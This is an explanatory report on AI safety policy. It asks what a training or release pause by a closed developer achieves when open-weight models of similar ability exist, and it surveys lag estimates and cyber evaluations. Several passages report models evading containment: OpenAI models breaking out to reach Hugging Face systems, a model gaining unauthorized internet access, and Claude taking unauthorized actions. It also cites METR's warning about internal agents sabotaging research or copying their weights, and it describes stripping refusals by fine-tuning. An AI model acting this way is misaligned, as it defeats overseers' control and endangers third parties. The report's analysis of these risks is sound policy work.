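# What a pause on closed AI developers achieves when comparable open-weight models are already public

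## Why published weights complicate a pause

A triggered pause halts the training, internal use or release of an AI model once the model is found to have crossed a capability threshold. Such a threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a rule or a company's own commitment takes effect. Common examples include the ability to break into well-defended computer systems without human help and the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has such thresholds in its safety policy, and in 2026 both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic halted parts of their work on safety grounds.

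Such a pause is easiest to justify when nobody else has a comparable model. Suppose a company reports a crossing when other developers have already published models of similar ability for anyone to download, or are a few months from doing so. A company board, regulator or legislature then has to decide who must stop doing what. The reporting company is the obvious candidate, but a rule that binds only that company leaves others free to carry on, including developers preparing to publish more models, people adapting the ones already public, websites distributing them, and anyone who has a copy.

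### What publishing the weights does

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which start out more or less random. During training, a program repeatedly has the model predict a piece of text, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Later stages reward the model for completing tasks. Whatever the model learns to do is stored in the weights. The software for running them is fairly ordinary, so anyone with the weight files and enough computing hardware can run the model.

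A closed model is either unreleased or available only through its developer's own service. The weights stay on the developer's machines, so the developer can inspect both requests and answers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's safeguards. According to a Japanese summary of it, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI runs classifiers to block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, searches for misuse across several accounts at once, and reserves some of its strongest cyber and life-science capabilities for vetted professionals. These measures work only because requests pass through computers that OpenAI controls.

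An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. (The term is narrower than "open source", since the developer may keep the training data and code private.) There are good reasons to publish weights. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to an outside company, and a researcher can examine its internals directly. Unfortunately, the same freedoms mean that a pause cannot stop people from running or modifying the model.

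The developer can take down its own download page, but other sites and private drives will already hold copies, and nobody tracks who has them. A copy runs without contacting the developer, even on a machine with no internet connection, so the developer can't monitor its use or ban the user. Safeguards also don't reliably survive publication. A model's refusals of dangerous requests depend on its weights, so a user who has the weights can weaken them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples the user chooses. If the developer supplied a separate filter program, the user can choose not to run it. A licence may forbid all this, but the developer has to discover a breach before it can enforce the licence.

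According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has a central control that cuts off an unreleased research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. No equivalent exists for published weights. A closed developer can withdraw a model it has misjudged the next day, but a developer that publishes weights has to judge the model correctly before release, using the tests available at the time, even though other people will go on improving it for years.

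### The three things a pause can stop

A developer that pauses AI can stop training a model further, stop its own staff from using it, or stop releasing it to customers, and it can do any one of these without the others. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already separates deployment from development. OpenAI must sufficiently minimize the associated risks before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" threshold. At the higher "Critical" threshold, it must also have safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

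Open-weight models most weaken the case for stopping release. The main reason to withhold a model from customers is to keep its abilities from people who would misuse them, but an attacker who cannot buy access to the closed model can download a comparable open one, and may prefer it because nobody monitors its use. This is the basis of the marginal-risk argument, that releasing the closed model would add little risk beyond what already exists. Withholding can also push legitimate customers toward an open model with weaker safeguards. The strength of these arguments depends on whether the open model is comparable at the dangerous task, which a similar score on a general benchmark does not establish.

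Published weights do little to weaken the case for restricting a company's internal use of its own models. That case goes back at least to METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). METR, which evaluates AI systems, pointed out that a model working as an agent inside a company could try to sabotage research or copy its own weights off the company's hardware, and that tests before public release do nothing to catch this. According to 日本時事新聞, models used internally at OpenAI can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Much of the danger therefore comes from this access. An equally able open-weight model on a stranger's computer has no such access to OpenAI, so its existence is hardly a reason for OpenAI to be less careful with its own models.

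*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a small case from July 2026, in which the company gave some staff a model it had trained for very long tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed, so the company paused access and used the failures to build better evaluations. It would have had the same reasons to pause if a rival had published an equivalent model that week.

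Open-weight models change what a company loses when it stops using its own models internally. Developers use their best models to speed up their own research, so a company that stops gives up some of its lead, and developers who publish their weights may gain part of what it loses.

When a company stops further training, it does not produce a more capable model that could leak or whose outputs others could use to train a cheaper imitation (a practice known as distillation). But other developers go on training, and anyone can continue training a model whose weights are public. So the most capable closed model stays the same while the best downloadable one keeps improving. The pause can still succeed, whatever others publish, if the company needs and uses the time to make its own training process safe, but one company's pause is not enough to keep an ability out of the world.

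### The pauses of 2026

The pause closest to the textbook case came in August. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have a Critical level of cyber capability. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, on the company's latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure computing environments. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The added monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

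Astra was one of two reasons OpenAI gave for its August pause. The other was a July incident in which OpenAI models under evaluation got around the controls separating them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI company. The pause therefore can't be attributed to the threshold alone. There is also some doubt about what the threshold required. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached Critical. But the framework itself calls for safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, so a company that believed its safeguards were adequate could keep going. Anyone drafting a binding rule has to choose whether to require a pause whenever a model reaches the threshold or only when the safeguards are not ready.

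OpenAI paused training again in September, after a model in training gained unauthorized internet access. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the November account, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quoted the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and reported that it expected to pause again. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, the halt covered training, evaluation and any running of the models with tools, while ChatGPT and the public API worked as normal.

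Anthropic's first halt, over the summer, covered only some training environments. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused them to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its models. The company also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei wrote, "We undertook it proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (quoted in Faisal's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, 2026). The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

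凤凰网's *Anthropic主动给AI踩刹车* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists better protection of the model's weights and better alignment (making models behave as intended) among the purposes of the postponement. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would gain nearly everything that a downloader gains from published weights. According to the report, smaller-scale internal research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up part of the lost time.

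After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it internally for research on making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei said the wait could lengthen over time (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

These pauses are decent evidence that a large developer can stop important work for weeks and start again. The companies were mostly trying to contain and secure their own models, so the pauses are poor evidence about the open-weight problem. OpenAI's August statement does not mention open-weight models. None of the pauses took an existing product away from customers, and that is the kind of pause a public equivalent undercuts most.

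### Proposals to make pauses binding

A company can abandon a voluntary commitment when rivals press ahead. Under an earlier policy, Anthropic pledged to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Explaining the decision, one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

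Nine months later, Amodei proposed a law that would also bind the competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) names five principles for legislation: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outside experts with the kind of access employees have), speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without human guidance), and pacing the frontier. According to 凤凰网, regulators could block training or deployment when a model reaches a capability threshold and its safeguards have not kept up, and companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Andrew Yoon, research director of the nonprofit CivAI, told reporters that neither this wait nor Anthropic's own 14-day wait would contain the risk.

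This is some way short of a general pause, which Amodei calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei (2026) had already written in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September, that pacing does not mean halting training. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the same month, would go much further by outlawing superintelligent AI and pausing advanced AI development.

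None of Amodei's five headings refers to open weights, and the measures under them suit a company that still controls its model. An evaluator can work inside Anthropic. A regulator can block a developer from publishing weights, but once they are published, there is no single deployment to block. For rivals abroad, Amodei's September plan relies on international coordination and export controls. Both could slow the training of future models, but neither affects weights that people have already downloaded.

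### Already at the threshold, or some months below it

Much of the disagreement about pauses arises because people have different situations in mind. In one, an open-weight model already has the dangerous capability that triggered the pause. Almost anyone determined to get that capability can then do so even if the closed model is withheld. The closed developer may still have good reasons to stop training or internal use, and it may be wise not to advance the capability further. But protection against misuse of the existing capability has to come mainly from other measures, such as defending the likely targets.

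When the best open-weight model is still some months behind, a pause on releasing a closed model keeps its abilities from the public for a limited time. Suppose an open equivalent will appear in six months. If the closed developer holds its model back for two months, nobody outside the company has those abilities during that time, and the closed model then comes out with safeguards four months before the open one. If the developer waits eight months, the open model comes out first, and for the last two months the public has only the version whose safeguards users can remove. A long pause on one company can therefore have a worse result than a short one, unless it also covers the developers who are about to publish open weights.

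An open-weight model just below the threshold may cross it after release, because people who hold the weights can fine-tune it or connect it to better tools. A finding that the public models are safely behind can therefore go out of date even if no one publishes a new model.

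## Measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open-weight models is the time from when the first closed model reaches a given level on some measure, such as a test score, to when the first open-weight model reaches it.

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before answering, on September 12, 2024, and it set new highs on several benchmarks. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1, which matched several of those scores. The lag at those scores was 130 days, or 4.3 months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) also finds a 130-day lag for R1, using a general index of model ability.

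Other tests give very different lags for the same OpenAI model, o1, so a lag means little unless the test is named. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that the original R1 fell short of o1 on their own selection of reasoning benchmarks. DeepSeek's updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, a lag of 8.5 months. On WeirdML, a private test of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, open-weight models had still not caught up with o1 after 11 months, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*.

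All of these figures look backward, measuring how much earlier a closed model first did as well as an existing open-weight model. Someone deciding on a pause would rather know when an open-weight model will match today's best closed model. Nobody can calculate that yet, but a closed model that is still unmatched gives a minimum lag. If it reached some score in April and no open-weight model has reached it by October, the lag at that score is at least six months.

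A new open-weight model often passes several scores at once, and its lag behind closed models can differ at each one. Suppose closed models reached 40 points on a test in January and 50 points in May, and the best open-weight model jumps from 35 to 50 in July. The lag is six months at 40 points and two months at 50. A study that uses only the new model's score will report two months. But a capability threshold is a fixed score, and if that score is 40 points, only closed developers had the capability for six months.

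The measured lag also depends on the day the counting stops. In Raschka's figures from December 3, 2026, the newest available, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. No better open-weight model had appeared by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1.

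The release-day figure better shows how long only closed developers have an ability. The running figure shows how far behind the public models are on the day someone has to make a decision. Published estimates include both kinds, often with little indication of which one is being used.

### Estimates of general ability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones on this index by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3). The average gap in score was 7 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but for part of 2024 there was no gap because Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched the best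 closed model.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026 with a slightly different method and found a gap of four months, or 8 points, for the year so far. For each day from January 1 to May 28, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. To test this, they resampled their benchmark results many times and recalculated every model's score. They counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

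That rule is generous because it can count an open-weight model as caught up even if it scores slightly lower. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 at 150.0 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. The uncertainty ranges for Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap heavily, so the rule can treat them as tied. If the open-weight model must score higher, Epoch AI's average lag rises from four months to six. Four months is the right figure for estimating when the public might already have an equivalent model, and six for being fairly sure that it does.

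Another 2026 analysis measured the gap separately on each of 17 benchmarks. For most of them, it set score levels five percentage points apart and compared when the first closed and first open-weight models crossed each level. It excluded a crossing if a model that hadn't been tested on the benchmark would probably have reached that level sooner. This left about 110 data points. Open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight with private questions.

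On June 16, 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so the lag was six months.

CAISI used a technique from school testing called item response theory. Each model *i* gets an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

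p = 1 / (1 + e^(δⱼ − θᵢ)).

The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task by finding the values that best fit all the results, in this case from 15 benchmarks and 35 models. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise that model's chance to about 91%. The method can compare models that were not all given the same tests. But it reduces everything a model can do to a single number, so a model that is good at mathematics and poor at long tasks may get the same number as one with the opposite profile.

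### Estimates of hacking ability

Of the dangerous capabilities, cyberattack has by far the best estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber skills since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) evaluates GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with two kinds of test.

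The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw or breaking a cipher. A technically minded novice could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 call for more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months before it. V4-Pro, which came out in April, matched Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

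The second kind of test had each model carry out a whole attack by itself on a simulated company network. The network AISI describes in detail has about 20 machines, and the attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about as far along as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is also about seven months older and was not at the frontier of cyber ability even when it was new.

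AISI's range of 4 to 7 months combines the two results for GLM-5.2. AISI had previously found a lag of 6 to 10 months on similar internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. It regards the simulated networks as the weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it loses track of what it is doing over a long task.

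CAISI also found a lag of four months, the same as on AISI's short tasks, and judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. But a lag of a few months can mean a big difference in ability. One of CAISI's benchmarks asks a model to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and awards points for each stage reached. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the points. GPT-5.5, only two months older, earned 41%, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April, earned 57%.

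Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes a cyber version of Epoch's index, built from about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well a model constructs cyberattacks. By October 2026 the top open-weight model was GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the leading closed models in October scored 171. Mantell and Stewart estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by 6 to 7 months, but warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

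That looks worse than AISI's 4 to 7 months mostly because of the end date Epoch AI chose. It counted back from October, but Cloutier and colleagues were already writing about GLM-5.3 on August 21. The first closed models to score above 160 date from April, so GLM-5.3 probably trailed them by less than five months when it came out.

Mythos Preview also shows how uncertain even a recent lag can be. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in late September that models with a similar ability to build complete attacks had arrived, five months after Mythos Preview. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.3 was still 5 points below Mythos Preview in October, so the lag at Mythos Preview's score was at least six months and still growing. Both findings can hold if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of thing less well. Direct tests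 against a threshold are needed to determine whether it is good enough to count as dangerous.

### Why the estimates disagree

GLM-5.2 is a convenient case because many people compared it with earlier closed models. Another comparison, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), matches each leading open-weight model to the earliest closed model with an equal score on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

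| Who made the comparison | What they measured | Closest closed model | Lag when GLM-5.2 came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, the developer | Standard coding benchmarks | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | About 2 months |
| yaroslavvb | General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | 15 general benchmarks | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
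| Cloutier and colleagues | Coding, research and office tasks done by agents | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The same weights, on the same release date, are anywhere from two to seven months behind.

Much of the spread comes from public test questions. Once questions are on the internet, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model then partly remembers the answers. Developers can also train on tasks that closely resemble a popular benchmark. Closed developers have the same incentives, but the evidence suggests that open-weight developers act on them more. Z.ai's own claim illustrates this. On a private software test that CAISI wrote, in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6. It scored 42%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. On SWE-bench Verified,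 an older public test of software repair, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%.

(Some tests are also just too easy by now. On three mathematics benchmarks GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99%, and so did nearly every closed model. A test that everyone passes will make any lag look short.)

The lag of 8 to 10 months measured on private tests may be somewhat too long. Testers don't like sending private questions to the developer's own servers, so they often rent the open-weight model from another company that promises not to keep the data. If that company has set the model up slightly wrong, the model scores lower than it should, and the fault is hard to spot. OpenAI also had access to part of one "private" mathematics test, which could have inflated closed models' scores. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and it checked its setup by reproducing two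 of Z.ai's published results. It still found a lag of six months for general ability. The true lag on unfamiliar problems is probably closer to six months, or more, than to three.

The gap also depends on the skill being tested. Open-weight models tend to do better on short, self-contained problems than on long tasks where errors accumulate, as they did in AISI's tests. They trail by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, according to one of the studies collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The testers' effort affects the result too. AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. An attacker who spent a few weeks on tuning might get more out of them.

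All of these estimates count from the day a closed model became available to somebody outside the company, which is later than the day it finished training. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Mythos finished in mid-February 2026, as they suppose, Anthropic released a model of that class to the general public 114 days later, in June. Open-weight developers also hold back finished models for a while. The lag between laboratories is therefore the public lag, plus the time the closed developer held back its model, minus the time the open-weight developer held back its own.

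This last correction matters for a triggered pause because the trigger is often a model that nobody outside the developer has used, as with OpenAI's Astra in August. If the developer would normally have spent three months testing the model before release, and open models usually match a public release four months later, an open equivalent is about seven months away when training ends.

### Matching an estimate to a threshold

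AISI's simulated networks are the closest match for a threshold about carrying out a whole cyberattack without human help, and they suggest a lag of nearly seven months. They are easier than real networks in one important respect, since no defenders are watching and nothing happens if the model sets off an alarm. The short tasks and Epoch AI's cyber index are more relevant to a threshold about finding flaws and writing code to exploit them. Both suggest that an equivalent open-weight model comes out four or five months after the first closed one. All of these cyber estimates predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the current lag could be shorter.

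A threshold about AI systems doing AI research is harder to match to a measurement of the lag. The closest measurements are CAISI's private software test and the agent tasks of Cloutier and colleagues, which make six months a reasonable starting point. For this threshold, the lag should be counted from when the model exists inside the company, because the danger begins with internal use.

No usable estimate of the lag exists for biological weapons. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but it measured only how often and in how much detail the model answered, not whether the answers were correct. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. A board that needs a number for biology can use the lag from the general indexes, roughly four to six months, but that would be a guess.

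The cautious way to round a guess about the lag depends on the decision it informs. For someone preparing defences, it is cautious to assume a short lag, because they will then prepare sooner. For a company that wants to release its own model because the public will soon have an equivalent anyway, it is cautious to assume a longer lag, because a short one would help justify the release.

### The further delay before a model runs at home

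A model that anyone can download may still be too large to run on a home computer. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Even when compressed to one byte each, as is common, they take up more than a thousand gigabytes of memory, while a good consumer graphics card has a few dozen. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips.

Smaller open-weight models take longer to catch up than larger ones. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models small enough for a consumer graphics card match a frontier model's performance within a year of its release. That year includes the wait for the first open-weight equivalent, so if the first equivalent takes four months, one that runs on a consumer card follows up to eight months later.

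How much this extra delay helps depends on the attacker. An individual who wants to work at home, without a hosting company seeing, may have to wait for most of the year. A criminal group can rent the hardware as soon as the weights are released, and the price won't stop it. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at AISI's simulated networks cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. (AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so actual costs may differ.) V4-Pro is less capable at hacking, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt.

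### Whether the lag is shrinking

Respectable evidence suggests the lag is shrinking. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5–22 months, depending on the task, and few recent estimates come near 22 months. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found a lag of nearly 10 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and about 2–3.5 months for the leading open-weight models since then. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months.

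Cloutier and colleagues argue that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. In their account, a closed developer makes an advance, and the others then work out how it was done, partly through distillation, and close the gap. This took 8.5 months for reasoning models. For models that work as agents, it took 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. The description of cycles is persuasive, but the claim of halving is less so, because six months is about 70% of 8.5, there have only been three eras, and the researchers chose where each began and which tests represent it. They also say that Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but that they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

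The evidence for a growing lag comes mostly from older data. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has widened since, on both public and private tests. The two sets of tests share no questions, so their agreement is some evidence that the widening is real. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four, but this is weak evidence because four months is well within the earlier estimate's margin of error and the method changed in between. Both analyses end before the strong open-weight releases of summer and autumn 2026.

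The apparent trend depends heavily on the starting date. In yaroslavvb's data, the gap is widest for DeepSeek V3, in the last week of December 2024. In the 17-benchmark analysis, it is narrowest for R1, less than four weeks later. Open-weight models therefore appear to be catching up if the comparison starts with V3 in the first dataset, and falling behind if it starts with R1 in the second.

The lag in general ability most likely rises and falls with each new kind of model, with no clear trend since early 2025. The evidence that the lag is narrowing is better for cyber, because AISI kept the same 70 tasks to compare models over time. But its 2026 result is based on two open-weight models, and AISI cautions that this result does not predict how fast others will match the big jumps of April 2026. GLM-5.3 came close to matching those jumps within about five months, which suggests that the lag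 did not suddenly widen.

Extending the downward trend in the lag until it reaches zero would be a mistake. Dborin's *Prediction* used a plot of the lag on the Artificial Analysis index to forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026. Raschka measured the lag on that day and found the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

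## Testing whether a public model has reached the threshold

A capability threshold is a fixed level of ability, so the lag behind closed models isn't enough to tell whether a given open-weight model has reached it. If closed models crossed a threshold in April and open-weight models trail by six months, the open-weight models are over it by November, even though they are still six months behind. If closed models crossed it only last week, an open-weight model three months behind is probably still under it.

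A threshold may concern only one skill, and a model can match the leading models at finding software flaws but be far behind them at turning those flaws into attacks.

An attacker doesn't need the best model, either. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes criminal hacking as an economy of many specialists, most of which is not limited by any single task. A privately run model that is fairly good at many tasks could let a few people manage teams of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in. If a threshold is defined by whether a model helps human attackers rather than replaces them, a model well behind the frontier might cross it.

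### Setting up the test

The evaluator has to choose tasks that match the threshold. If the threshold is breaking into well-defended systems without human help, the matching task is a whole attack on a defended network. If it is helping novices make a pathogen, the matching test is an uplift trial, in which some novices attempt laboratory work with the model and others without it. Evaluators more often use automated question sets or have experts probe the model, because both are quicker and cheaper.

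The closed model and the open-weight model should both be tested without their providers' safeguards. Otherwise, a closed model whose answers were blocked would look incapable, and the open-weight model would seem to have caught up. When CAISI measured the abilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in July, it used versions with the outer filters switched off.

The next step is to allow for what an attacker could add through fine-tuning and better tools. This depends on the attacker, since a lone amateur may use a model as it comes, while a state agency can spend months adapting it. Evaluators often don't say which attacker they have in mind. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that evaluators specify six things before testing: the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money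 and time.

Finally, the evaluator compares the open-weight model with the closed model that triggered the pause, using the same tools, time limits and number of attempts. This can be hard for outsiders. OpenAI's Astra, for example, was unreleased when it triggered the August pause, so OpenAI was best placed to make the comparison. If a board is told that the public already has the capability, it should ask the company to run the best open-weight model through the same tests that triggered the pause.

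### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a test like this in August 2025, before publishing the weights of its model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that developers usually tested the version they were about to release, although attackers could modify it. The researchers therefore tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that a capable attacker could make.

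The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They made a version of the larger gpt-oss model that almost never refused requests. They then trained it further on biology, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text.

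The threshold was the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The main closed model used for comparison was OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below High in both fields. If the modified gpt-oss could not beat o3, it was presumably below High too. The open-weight models used for comparison were DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

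The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was good at long written answers about biological threats but worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. On four more tests, which the nonprofit SecureBio helped run, the model averaged about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 with browsing.

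The hacking results were much weaker. Extra training raised the score on professional-level challenges slightly, within the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures came from misjudging how long tools would take, misusing them, or giving up on promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge. More attempts would have raised the score only slowly, since the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching code offline could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system might well attract attention.

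Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability to what was already public, without significantly advancing the frontier. Their conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but one weakness in the test design made the case for release look weaker. The researchers gave only gpt-oss the extra training, so they underestimated how dangerous its open-weight rivals could become and probably overstated how much danger gpt-oss added. Other weaknesses could have made gpt-oss look too safe. The training sets were small, the tools were basic, the hacking practice included no real, previously unknown software flaws, and most of the biology tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

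The cyber results are now more outdated than the method. A year later, open-weight models could complete some attacks on simulated networks, and further training had produced large gains in hacking. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes all of the improvement to post-training. An attacker with a few million dollars might not achieve as much as Z.ai did, but evaluators can no longer assume that fine-tuning adds little.

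Government bodies have also begun testing other developers' models before the weights are released. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. On July 23, the British and American institutes published a joint evaluation of its hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). The four days left before the planned release were enough to warn people but hardly enough to repeat OpenAI's extra training. Neither this evaluation nor CAISI's July evaluation of GLM-5.2 included that step.

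### What evaluators found in GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is the best test case so far because several organisations with different interests examined it. Z.ai announced it on August 14, 2026, before releasing the weights.

Most of them used ExploitBench, the test of known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8. In each of its 41 tasks, the model receives a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that fixed the flaw, and tries to write code that exploits the flaw. A written description of an attack earns no points. A program runs the code and awards up to 16 points for how far the attack gets, from reaching the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses.

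CAISI published its assessment on September 17. Fasano and colleagues, who published their own assessment for Anthropic on September 29, report that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its results on October 30. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports those results along with the scores from CAISI and Z.ai. The table gives the share of available points.

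| Who ran ExploitBench | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
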